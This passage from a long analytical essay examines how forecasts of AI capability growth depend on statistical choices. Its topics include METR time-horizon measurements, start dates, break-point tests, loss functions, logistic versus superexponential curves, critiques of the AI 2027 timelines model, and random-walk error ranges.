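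If the largest model of the latest year is missing from the data, and the largest one with a compute estimate used a third as much, true growth of 5x over that year would look like 1.7x. Over the whole series since 2020, which spans growth of about 10,000x, the same gap would only lower the estimated growth rate from about 6x a year to 5x. The series can still give a reasonable long-run average, but it is poor evidence on whether growth has sped up or slowed since 2025.

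An analyst can fill the gap with a guess, but if the guess assumes that the company's training budget grew at the usual rate, the new point will fall near the old trend regardless of what the company actually spent. Forecasters should mark such points on the chart and check whether the conclusion holds without them.

### The effect of the start date

METR's measurements show how much the first date in a series can matter. When METR released its current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, it fitted exponential trends to the same measurements, starting the series in three different years. The trends give different dates for when the horizon will reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work. From an assumed present horizon of 12 hours, that would be a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings.

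| Data from | Doubling time | Days to a 167-hour horizon | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 747 | Early 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 | Mid-2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 | January 2027 |

The forecast counts from February 2026 because METR first published a time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that month. It uses METR's corrected estimate from March, which is about 12 hours. The choice of start year alone moves the forecast by more than a year. METR's original extrapolation, made in early 2025 when horizons were much shorter, put the 167-hour mark in 2030.

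Starting the series in 2019 averages out more noise because it includes more points. METR points out in a January 2026 note on the limitations of its method that the trend changes little whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. A reason to start in 2024 instead is that developers may have changed how they build models, in which case older points describe a process that no longer exists. But with fewer points, each error affects the trend more.

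Missing models affect this series too. METR warns readers not to treat the measurements on its page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon. A fit that starts in 2024 uses fewer data points than one that starts earlier, so missing models can affect it more.

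### Testing for a change of slope

Someone who prefers the later start date is claiming that the slope has changed, which can be tested. On a log scale, an exponential trend is the line a + b × t, where t is time and b is the slope. The rival curve bends at some date, after which its slope is b + c. If the estimate of c is more than about twice its standard error, chance alone would produce a bend that large less than 5% of the time.

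Testing whether a trend changed at a particular date only works if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. Anyone who looks at a chart and picks the date where the line seems to bend has in effect tried every date and kept the best. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real risk is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

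A stricter test puts the search itself on trial:

1. Fit a straight line to the real data and measure the scatter around it.
2. Generate a thousand artificial series that follow this line with the same scatter and have no bend.
3. In each series, search for the date at which adding a bend improves the fit most.
4. Accept the bend in the real data only if it improves the fit more than the best bend did in at least 95% of the artificial series.

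Epoch AI partly did this in 2024. It used a program to search for the best break date in training compute and compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. It then repeated the search on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

For frontier models, excluding the two AlphaGo programs, adding a bend to the trend line improved its score from 222 to 202 (lower is better), and the bent line scored better than the straight one in every resample. For notable models of all sizes, the bend worsened the score from 1,352 to 1,358, and the bent line scored better in only 42% of resamples. Epoch AI therefore accepted the slowdown at the frontier and kept the straight line for the wider group.

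Even the accepted break had an uncertain date. The best fit was January 2018, with a range from October 2016 to August 2019. Among notable models, the search sometimes placed the break so close to the end of the period that almost any recent growth rate could fit, and the range for that rate ran from 3.9x to 107,494x a year.

Resampling shows how stable a bend is in the data at hand, but the artificial series are still needed to show how often the same search would find a bend in data that have none. They probably would not have changed the verdict on the frontier slowdown, because the improvement in fit was so large, but they might matter in weaker cases.

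A more recent claim of this kind concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. If Epoch AI chose April 2024 after looking at the data, the claim needs the stricter test.

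A date chosen for a reason outside the data would be easier to defend. Epoch AI's dashboard starts its recent trend in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That five-month gap after the supposed break is small compared with the usual uncertainty about break dates, but it could mean that progress had already sped up for some other reason.

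The dashboard gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024 and 6 points a year for models without reasoning. These rates are for two different kinds of model, so their ratio does not measure how much the frontier has accelerated.

New data are the best check, since they can't have influenced the choice of date. If the index had gone back to 8 points a year at the start of 2026, the average since September 2024 would have dropped to about 12 by now. Epoch AI's figure is 14, which suggests that the faster growth was more than a lucky run of releases.

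### How task successes become a time horizon

Training compute is a physical quantity that someone could in principle count exactly. A time horizon is a statistical estimate, so errors can enter at more places. METR produces one as follows:

1. It assembles a suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between about a second and 30 hours.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.
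3. It runs the AI model on each task several times. A program scores every attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers check for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has two parameters, h and β. The chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds half the time on a 60-minute task, 80% of the time on a 15-minute task and 20% of the time on a four-hour task.

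With β at 0.5, the curve is shallower, and the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time falls from 15 minutes to less than 4. Two models can therefore have the same 50% horizon and very different reliability. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

Even at the task length where a model's overall chance of success is 50%, its chance varies from task to task. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people. AI agents usually finish much faster, so it doesn't measure how long a model can work alone.

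### How far the estimates can move

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in step 4 and published a note on how much other choices could change its results. Its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely, had been too strong and made the curves too shallow. The shallow curves raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, which made the trend slightly too steep. The fits from January 2026 predate the correction.

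| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizons of recent models |
|---|---|
| Regularisation mistake | Correction lowers them by up to 20% |
| Shape of the success curve | Reasonable alternatives lower them by up to 35% |
| Public tasks in the suite | Removing them lowers Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, most others change by 5–10% |
| Noise in task lengths | Correction might lower them by about 30%, with 0% to 60% possible |
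| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |

An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 shows why the shape of the curve matters. The model occasionally failed at very easy tasks. The standard curve treats such failures as almost impossible, so fitting it to these results produced a shallower slope. METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the model's record was now strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

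Removing public tasks is a way to check whether models had seen the answers in training. The 40% drop this caused for Claude Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from five research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those five, and the model does well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result, and it considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

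Task lengths are quite noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times lie within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their recorded lengths. This mainly affects results for the strongest models, because only they succeed at long tasks often enough for errors in those lengths to matter.

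To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, observed how the horizons changed and extended that relationship back to zero noise. This method is itself an extrapolation, and METR warns against relying on its exact results.

The errors overlap, so the percentages in the table can't just be added together. When METR adjusted for noise and removed the public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 came to 5 hours 20 minutes. From there, a 167-hour horizon is five doublings away instead of 3.8. That delays the forecast by about 100 days at the fastest of the three doubling times and by 230 days at the slowest. The choice of 2019 or 2024 as the starting year moved the forecast by 410 days.

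### Equal multiples and equal steps

A straight line on a log scale can make every doubling look like the same amount of progress. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced it with a flexible curve and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length.

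They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can handle 2-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to handle 30-minute ones. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit. The new curve scored better than a standard METR-style fit on all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two curves nearly coincide.

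METR's observations may explain the flat stretch. Its staff watched recordings of people working on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25% to 75% of the time. One such task can take people longer than another because its instructions are longer, which would make little difference to an AI model.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether multiplying the horizon by a given factor represents the same improvement everywhere on the chart, though they do not dispute the exponential growth that METR observed. Their question particularly affects the fit from 2024, because some of its earliest models had horizons in the flat stretch, where large multiples were easy to achieve. It also applies to a horizon of 167 hours. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody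 knows whether the next few doublings will be easy or hard.

### Whether bad timings would spoil the trend

METR's January 2026 note lists its own limitations. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The tasks are well defined and need little background knowledge, unlike most work. METR's designers also tend to choose tasks that models can't yet do but might in a year or two, which could bias the sample. Using the arithmetic mean of the human times instead of the geometric mean would increase the estimated task lengths by about 25%, and counting failed attempts would increase them further.

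METR argues that such errors hardly affect the long-run trend, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. But it also reports an objection from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the long tasks have no measured human times.

A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks twofold compared with the shortest, only one of those doublings would be false. In the nine months after METR published its original paper, horizons grew about sixfold, or 2.6 doublings. If one of those were false, the doubling time would be 5.7 months instead of 3.5. An error that is harmless for a trend since 2019 can therefore be serious for a claim about the latest year.

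Witkin, an outside critic, goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the data on human completion times are too poor to support any conclusion. METR recruited most of the people through its staff's professional networks and had about three successful times per task. It paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, though it also offered bonuses for speed. METR found that its own engineers solved problems from its code 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors did.

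Witkin also worries that many of the answers were in the models' training data, but METR's check on private tasks makes that look like a smaller problem for most models.

Defenders of the chart reply that if all the times are wrong in the same way, only the scale changes. They are right about the slope, because if every task really took a fifth as long, every horizon would shrink to a fifth and the doubling time would stay the same. But the date of a 167-hour horizon would move later by 2.3 doublings, or seven to fifteen months at the rates METR fitted.

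Witkin answers that the error in the times probably varies between tasks. Specialists might save little time on a one-minute task and a great deal on a ten-hour one. Correcting for this would narrow the range of task lengths and make the estimated growth slower. Suppose the times for the shortest tasks are right, the longest tasks really take a tenth as long as recorded, and the error grows steadily in between. The 13.3 doublings would then shrink to 10, and a doubling time of 196.5 days would become about 262 days. The correction is substantial, but growth on the corrected scale is still exponential.

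Witkin's claim that the chart supports no conclusion at all therefore seems too strong. His argument about long tasks is a good reason to distrust precise doubling times, especially those fitted to the last year or two. It can also be tested. One reader suggested that he write down how much faster he expects a different group of people to be, then ask METR or another research group to time them.

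## Choosing a curve and fitting it

Even if nobody disputed METR's timings, forecasters would still have to choose which kind of curve to draw through the points and what counts as a good fit. METR reads its measurements as exponential growth, but three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted the same measurements with a curve that had already begun to flatten. The group behind the AI 2027 scenario gave a large weight to a curve that reaches infinity within four years.

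### Three formulas

In these formulas, a is the level at the start, t is the time since then and T is the initial doubling time.

- Exponential: y = a × 2^(t/T)
- Logistic: y = K / (1 + (K/a − 1) × 2^(−t/T)), where K is the ceiling
- Superexponential: y = a × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)), where each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before

Many other curves also grow faster than an exponential. This one comes from adding up the lengths of the doublings. The first doubling takes T and each later one is shorter than the last by a fraction α, so n doublings take T × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α. This total stays below T/α for any n. If the first doubling takes a year and each one is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, and the curve goes to infinity at that point.

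The exponential has two parameters, while the logistic and the superexponential have three. The logistic approaches the exponential as K becomes very large, and the superexponential does so as α approaches zero. If a forecaster fits all three curves by the same rule, the logistic and the superexponential will therefore fit the past data at least as closely as the exponential does. A closer fit to the past alone doesn't justify the extra parameter.

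### Why early data hide a ceiling

As a logistic quantity approaches its ceiling, its percentage growth rate falls. At a fraction f of the ceiling, it grows at the rate r × (1 − f), where r is its rate when the ceiling is far away. The rate is 99% of r at 1% of the ceiling, 90% of r at 10%, and half of r at the halfway point. The halfway point is the inflection, where the amount added each year stops rising and begins to fall.

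Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

A quantity that levels off at 100 and one that keeps growing differ by only 7% after three years, but by a factor of 11 after ten.

With perfect measurements, three points would be enough to find the ceiling. In the last column, the exact values for years 1, 2 and 3 are about 1.98, 3.88 and 7.48, and solving the logistic formula for K gives 100. A measurement for year 3 that is 2% too low gives a ceiling of 48, and one that is 2% too high gives no ceiling. The choice of tasks alone often changes METR's horizons by a factor of 2.

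Even many data points may not be enough to fit an S-curve correctly. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier generated points from an S-curve, added random errors and refitted the curve as more points became available. The estimates were very bad during the exponential phase. The fitted curve was still wrong in the nearly straight middle part, with more than 40 points, and became right only once the data began to level off. This was an easy case, because the data came from the kind of curve Crozier was fitting.

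Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trace the problem to the damping, meaning whatever eventually slows the growth. Data from the growth phase contain little information about damping, so forecasts from S-curves tend to be poor unless the data extend past the inflection point. A forecaster who wants to include a ceiling usually needs other evidence for it. For an epidemic, this could be a count of the people who can still catch the disease.

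### One set of horizons, two conclusions

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which is equivalent to fitting an exponential. METR explains on its measurements page that in March 2025 an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line through the raw horizons or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects the logistic, a curve that levels off at a ceiling, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and because small changes in early data can greatly change the fitted ceiling.

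In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models that had been state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve to the horizons themselves rather than to their logarithms. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

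They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile existing forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. A later version, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract repeats the disclaimer.

The two groups reached different results partly because they used different loss functions. A loss function combines a curve's misses into a single number, which the fitting procedure minimizes. Both groups averaged the squared misses, but METR measured the misses in logarithms, while Ge and colleagues measured them in minutes.

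If a curve is 30% too high for both a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 160-minute horizon, it misses by 1.2 minutes and 48 minutes. The squares of these misses are 1.44 and 2,304, so the miss at 160 minutes counts 1,600 times as much in a least-squares fit. On the log scale, both misses are ln 1.3 and count equally.

A fit to raw minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. A curve could get all the growth from 3 seconds to 4 minutes wrong while adding little to its total error, even though that growth is 80-fold, twice the multiple from 4 minutes to 160 minutes. Since late 2024, as Ge and colleagues point out, the frontier had added roughly the same number of minutes each month, and a logistic curve is also nearly linear around its midpoint.

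METR's choice has the better statistical justification. Minimising squared misses works best when the measurement errors are about the same size at every point. METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so being off by a factor of 2 means an error of seconds for GPT-2 and hours for a recent model. Taking logarithms makes these errors similar in size.

The drawback of fitting on a log scale is that GPT-2 influences the trend as much as GPT-5 does. But a forecaster who distrusts the oldest points can keep the log scale and start the series later, which makes the decision to leave them out visible.

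### The error table

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error on the 15 horizons. The last column gives the square root of each error, which is a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, both logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, both flexible splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
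| Two components, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic scores much better than the other curves in the table, but it is the only one that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising squared error in minutes. METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-component curves to the successes and failures on individual tasks. They warn that the fits are therefore not directly comparable. They also acknowledge that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their models have more parameters than METR's.

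The bottom row shows that the ranking gives little evidence about which shape fits better. The curve in that row has two exponential components, and if one contributes nothing, it becomes a plain exponential like METR's. Under the same fitting rule, it could not have done worse than METR's curve, yet its error is more than eight times as large. A fairer comparison would also fit an exponential to raw minutes, or a logistic to the logarithms.

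### Growth from two components

The two-component model tries to explain the recent growth. It treats the horizon as the product of a model's base capability and a boost from reasoning, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. When Ge and colleagues made both components logistic, they found an inflection on 21 November 2024 for base capability and on 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth, and reasoning took over as those gains ran out. The horizon will level off unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

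They also prove that a product of logistic curves rises roughly exponentially at first and flattens once the last component passes its inflection. The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of its components' rates, so the total grows quickly while all the components are growing and slows as each one saturates.

However, the proof concerns a simpler product without the "1 +". Every component's growth rate falls from the start in that product, so the overall rate can only fall. The proof therefore describes how such growth could end, but it doesn't explain the faster growth METR found after 2024. The fitted model can produce that speed-up because the reasoning boost is negligible at first.

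### What later measurements settled

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so METR's data limit how high the single logistic's ceiling could be. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection, and METR measured its horizon at 137 minutes. The curve can't have been more than about 20 minutes above that measurement, because a larger miss would by itself exceed the total error in the table. The curve was therefore below about 157 minutes when GPT-5 came out, and lower still at the inflection, so its ceiling was below about five and a quarter hours.

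In December 2025, two months before the preprint appeared, METR published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. It later put this model at 320 minutes on its new task suite. METR (2026) reports that the change of suite raised the estimate by 11%, so the horizon was about 290 minutes on the suite that Ge and colleagues used. That is close to the highest ceiling the curve could have had, although the curve was still well below that ceiling at the time.

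Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours on the new suite, where GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the old one. Raising the limit on the ceiling by the same percentage gives about eight hours, so Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly above it. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the logistic fit first among S-curves that forecasters predicted too early. The others are repeated forecasts that solar installations would stop accelerating and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would level off. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, also wrote the story in AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the measurements support him on the logistic fit.

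The newer data refute the single logistic with its inflection in June 2025, but they don't rule out growth eventually flattening. A logistic fitted to them would have a later inflection and a higher ceiling. If the ceiling has to rise every time a new model comes out, though, the curve isn't much use for forecasting.

The two-component model has to be judged separately because its forecast was almost the same as that of METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026. The exponential has a doubling time of seven months, which gives six to seven hours for February 2026 when started from GPT-5's horizon on the new suite. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was above both forecasts, so the result counted against the long-run exponential as well as the two-component model.

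The two curves diverge only after July 2026, when the two-component model starts to level off. The reasoning component can at most double after its inflection point. METR's suite is poorly suited to detecting a plateau because its results above 16 hours are unreliable, so a plateau at 20 hours could look the same as continued growth. Results might even appear to level off because models succeed at nearly all of the suite's tasks.

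### Four shapes that fit equally well

In February 2026 an independent analyst used a Bayesian model to compare four curve shapes on data from METR's new suite. The most recent model in the data was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameters, and updates it with the data.

The analyst borrowed the basic statistical model from educational testing. It assigns each AI model an ability, and each task a difficulty and a measure of how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of a task's length, meaning the time people need to do it, but varies a lot among tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

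The analyst then fitted four curves to ability over time: a straight line (which means an exponential horizon), a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve. In these data, the power law also made the horizon grow faster than exponentially. All four curves had a Brier score of 0.067. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A second score, based on predicting results left out of the fit, differed by at most about 6 points between the curves.

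The curves gave very different forecasts. The straight line, the quadratic and the power law all eventually reach a 50% horizon of one month, but the saturating curve almost never does. Weighting the quadratic and the power law equally, the analyst expected an 80% horizon of 125 years around April 2031. The straight line reaches that about 1.7 years later, and a forecaster who prefers the saturating curve would probably never expect it.

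A METR researcher objected that the new suite's data don't go back far enough, and that older models would rule out some of the shapes. The analyst added the older models, and the scores then differed by at most about 3 points. Adding them also revealed a kink in the trend that none of the four smooth curves follows well.

The priors deserve more suspicion because AI coding tools chose them and the analyst said only that they appeared reasonable. The priors strongly influence the forecast when the data can't distinguish between the curves.

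The near-tie may also result from how the curves are tested. Such scores usually come from predicting one left-out task result at a time. The AI model's other results already indicate its ability, so the assumed trend hardly affects the prediction. Leaving out the newest AI models entirely would test the curve more strictly.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the logarithm of METR's time horizon and to three other measures of AI capability, and tested how well each curve predicted later results from earlier ones. For the time horizon and two of the other measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

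Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The comparison is good evidence that growth sped up, but it can't show whether growth is about to flatten, because none of the eight curves had a ceiling.

### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 with a model of when AI companies would develop a "superhuman coder". A superhuman coder is a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply.

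The simpler version of that model extends METR's 80% horizon until it reaches the length required for such a system. One of the two main forecasters set that length at 1.5 months, and the other set it at 10 years. They gave 40% to 45% of the weight to the superexponential formula and about as much to an exponential. Both curves started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, but in the superexponential each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

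titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected that this curve goes to infinity after 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1) whatever the starting horizon. titotal, the pseudonym of a computational physicist, reports that a reader changed the starting value in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035.

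The 10% was also fixed, with no uncertainty range. The next table shows how much the results depend on it. The table counts a month as 167 working hours and leaves out the model's separate assumption that AI will speed up AI research.

| Each doubling shorter by | Reaches 1.5 months after | Reaches 10 years after | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
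| 5% | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

A 10-year horizon is 80 times as long as a 1.5-month one. Growing from the shorter to the longer takes 28 months on the exponential, but only 4 months if each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before. On a steep superexponential, therefore, the horizon required for a superhuman coder makes little difference to the forecast date.

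titotal also fitted two different superexponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. They were almost indistinguishable over the past. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, when the other had reached only a few months. titotal concluded that 11 points can't support even three parameters, let alone the nine or more in the full model.

In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data. They defended the superexponential with two arguments that don't depend on the fit:

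- An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if AI gets there with a finite amount of computing power and research, growth must become superexponential at some point.
- Long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do, because they all depend on planning and on noticing mistakes. A system that can manage a task of 1,000 years may need to learn little more to manage one of 2,000.

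titotal had disputed earlier versions of both. An infinite horizon seemed unreasonable to titotal, because people could accomplish an enormous amount if they had unlimited time. The forecasters' own original write-up had also conceded that METR counts how often a model succeeds, not whether it beats a person, so the horizon stays finite if success keeps falling as tasks get longer. On the second argument, titotal replied that AI models learn from examples, which are more plentiful for short tasks than for long ones, so the later doublings could be harder.

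Part of this dispute is about wording. The forecasters define a task's length by how long it takes people, but they found that some critics were thinking of its absolute difficulty, such as the number of steps. By the forecasters' definition, an infinite horizon only requires completing every task that people can, often enough and efficiently enough. It sounds absurd if it is taken to mean completing tasks of unlimited difficulty.

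Even on their definition, the first argument shows only that the curve must eventually bend upwards if AI is ever to become that capable. It doesn't show that the bend began at 15 minutes, or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The forecasters consider their case stronger at long horizons, and a revised version of the model often delayed the start of superexponential growth. So titotal's criticism of the 10% figure still holds.

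titotal also found mistakes that had nothing to do with the shape. Running the model backwards implied that AI research had been much slower in 2022 than one of the forecasters believed, which led to a bug in the code. Fixing it moved the median arrival date back by nine months. All the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, with a few of the forecasters' own, moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

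The group also admitted that a chart its members had shared online did not come from the model. In December 2025 it replaced the model with the one described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. A large part of that delay comes from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before then. Despite the later dates, the forecasters now think they should have given more than 45% probability to superexponential growth, the curve shape that titotal criticized.

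Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expresses the view that 50% horizons are already growing superexponentially. For the 80% horizons in the AI 2027 model, the data don't yet distinguish superexponential from exponential growth. In February 2026, ten months after April 2025, the exponential curve reaches 70 minutes and the superexponential curve 78. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from that month, imply about 70 minutes, but with METR's usual uncertainty they fit either curve. The curves don't differ by a factor of 2 until November 2026, about 19 months after April 2025.

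### Choices a forecaster can defend

A forecaster should fit the logarithms of the data if measurements tend to be wrong by a percentage or a factor, though raw values make more sense if the errors tend to be a fixed amount, as with a thermometer. The forecaster should choose between the two scales before looking at the forecasts, to avoid being tempted by the one that gives the preferred answer.

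When comparing curves, a forecaster should fit and score all of them with the same loss function. Squared errors give outliers a lot of influence, so it helps to repeat the fit with absolute errors, which are less sensitive to them. If the inflection date moves by a year between the two fits, the data don't determine it.

Each additional parameter should improve predictions for data not used in the fit. With 11 or 15 points, a third parameter is already hard to justify this way. A forecaster with outside reasons to expect a ceiling or shrinking doublings can still include them, but should use those reasons to set the parameter's value and show how the forecast changes when that value changes, as in the table of doublings above.

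When several curves remain plausible, the forecaster can keep them all and give each a weight. For example, a forecaster might give 50% to the exponential in that table, 30% to the superexponential with doublings that shrink by 10%, and 20% to a logistic that levels off below a 1.5-month horizon. If we treat each curve as exact, the chance of reaching that horizon rises to 30% at 29 months, when the superexponential reaches it, and to 80% at 45 months, when the exponential does. It stays at 80% because the logistic never reaches that horizon.

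The weights apply to these probabilities, not to the dates, because 29 months, 45 months and "never" can't be averaged. Dropping the logistic to get an average would hide a one-in-five chance that the horizon never reaches the threshold.

New measurements then change the weights. If a result was twice as likely under one curve as under another, the ratio of the first curve's weight to the second's doubles. A result of 70 minutes in February 2026 was about equally likely under the exponential and the superexponential, so it should hardly have changed the ratio of their weights.

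## Setting an error range

Forecasters who draw the same curve can still disagree about how far the outcome might stray from it. Suppose two of them expect a quantity to reach 100 in ten years, and it reaches 200. One had put the chance of missing by a factor of 2 or more in either direction at 23%, so the result is no great surprise. The other had put it at less than one in 4,000 and has to conclude that the trend has broken. Both could have used the same 20 years of data and differed only in how they interpreted its fluctuations.

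### Temporary noise and lasting shocks

Let y be the natural logarithm of the quantity, so that a difference of 0.15 in y means a difference of about 16% in the quantity. A forecaster can treat the past as a fixed line with noise around it:

y(t) = y(0) + μ × t + noise

Here μ is the average yearly step. The noise is temporary, as measurement errors often are, so a value far above the line this year does not help predict next year's.

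The alternative is a random walk with drift. Each year's log value is last year's plus an average step, called the drift, plus a shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

A series that follows a random walk does not tend to return to a trend line after a shock. If a manufacturer loses half a year to a failed process and never makes up the time, every later value is lower than it would have been. These shocks add up, so the series can end up far from a line drawn through its early years.

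The forecasts also start from different points. A fixed-line forecast extends the fitted line regardless of where the latest observation lies, while a random-walk forecast starts from that observation. Suppose the last of 21 yearly values is 0.3 above the fitted line on a natural-log scale, or 35% higher. The fixed-line forecaster expects the excess to be gone by next year, while the random-walk forecaster expects it to stay.

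The random-walk forecaster also estimates the drift from only the first and last values, because the average step is the total change divided by the number of steps. If the first value was on the line, the high last value adds 0.3/20, or 0.015 a year, to the drift. After ten years the two central forecasts differ by 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45, a factor of 1.6. The forecasters in the opening example could agree on a central line only because the first and last points of their data happened to lie on it.

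### How the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a random-walk forecast should be. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of past steps used to estimate the drift, and T the number of years ahead. If the shocks are independent of each other, the derivation is short:

1. The value in T years will be today's value, plus T times the true drift, plus the sum of T new shocks.
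2. The forecast is today's value plus T times the estimated drift.
3. The error is therefore T times the mistake in the drift, plus the sum of the new shocks.
4. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add, so the sum of the new shocks has variance K² × T.
5. The estimated drift is an average of m steps, so its variance is K²/m. Multiplying the mistake by T multiplies its variance by T², which gives K² × T²/m.
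6. The past shocks that distorted the drift are independent of the new ones, so these two variances also add.

The result is:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (T + T²/m)

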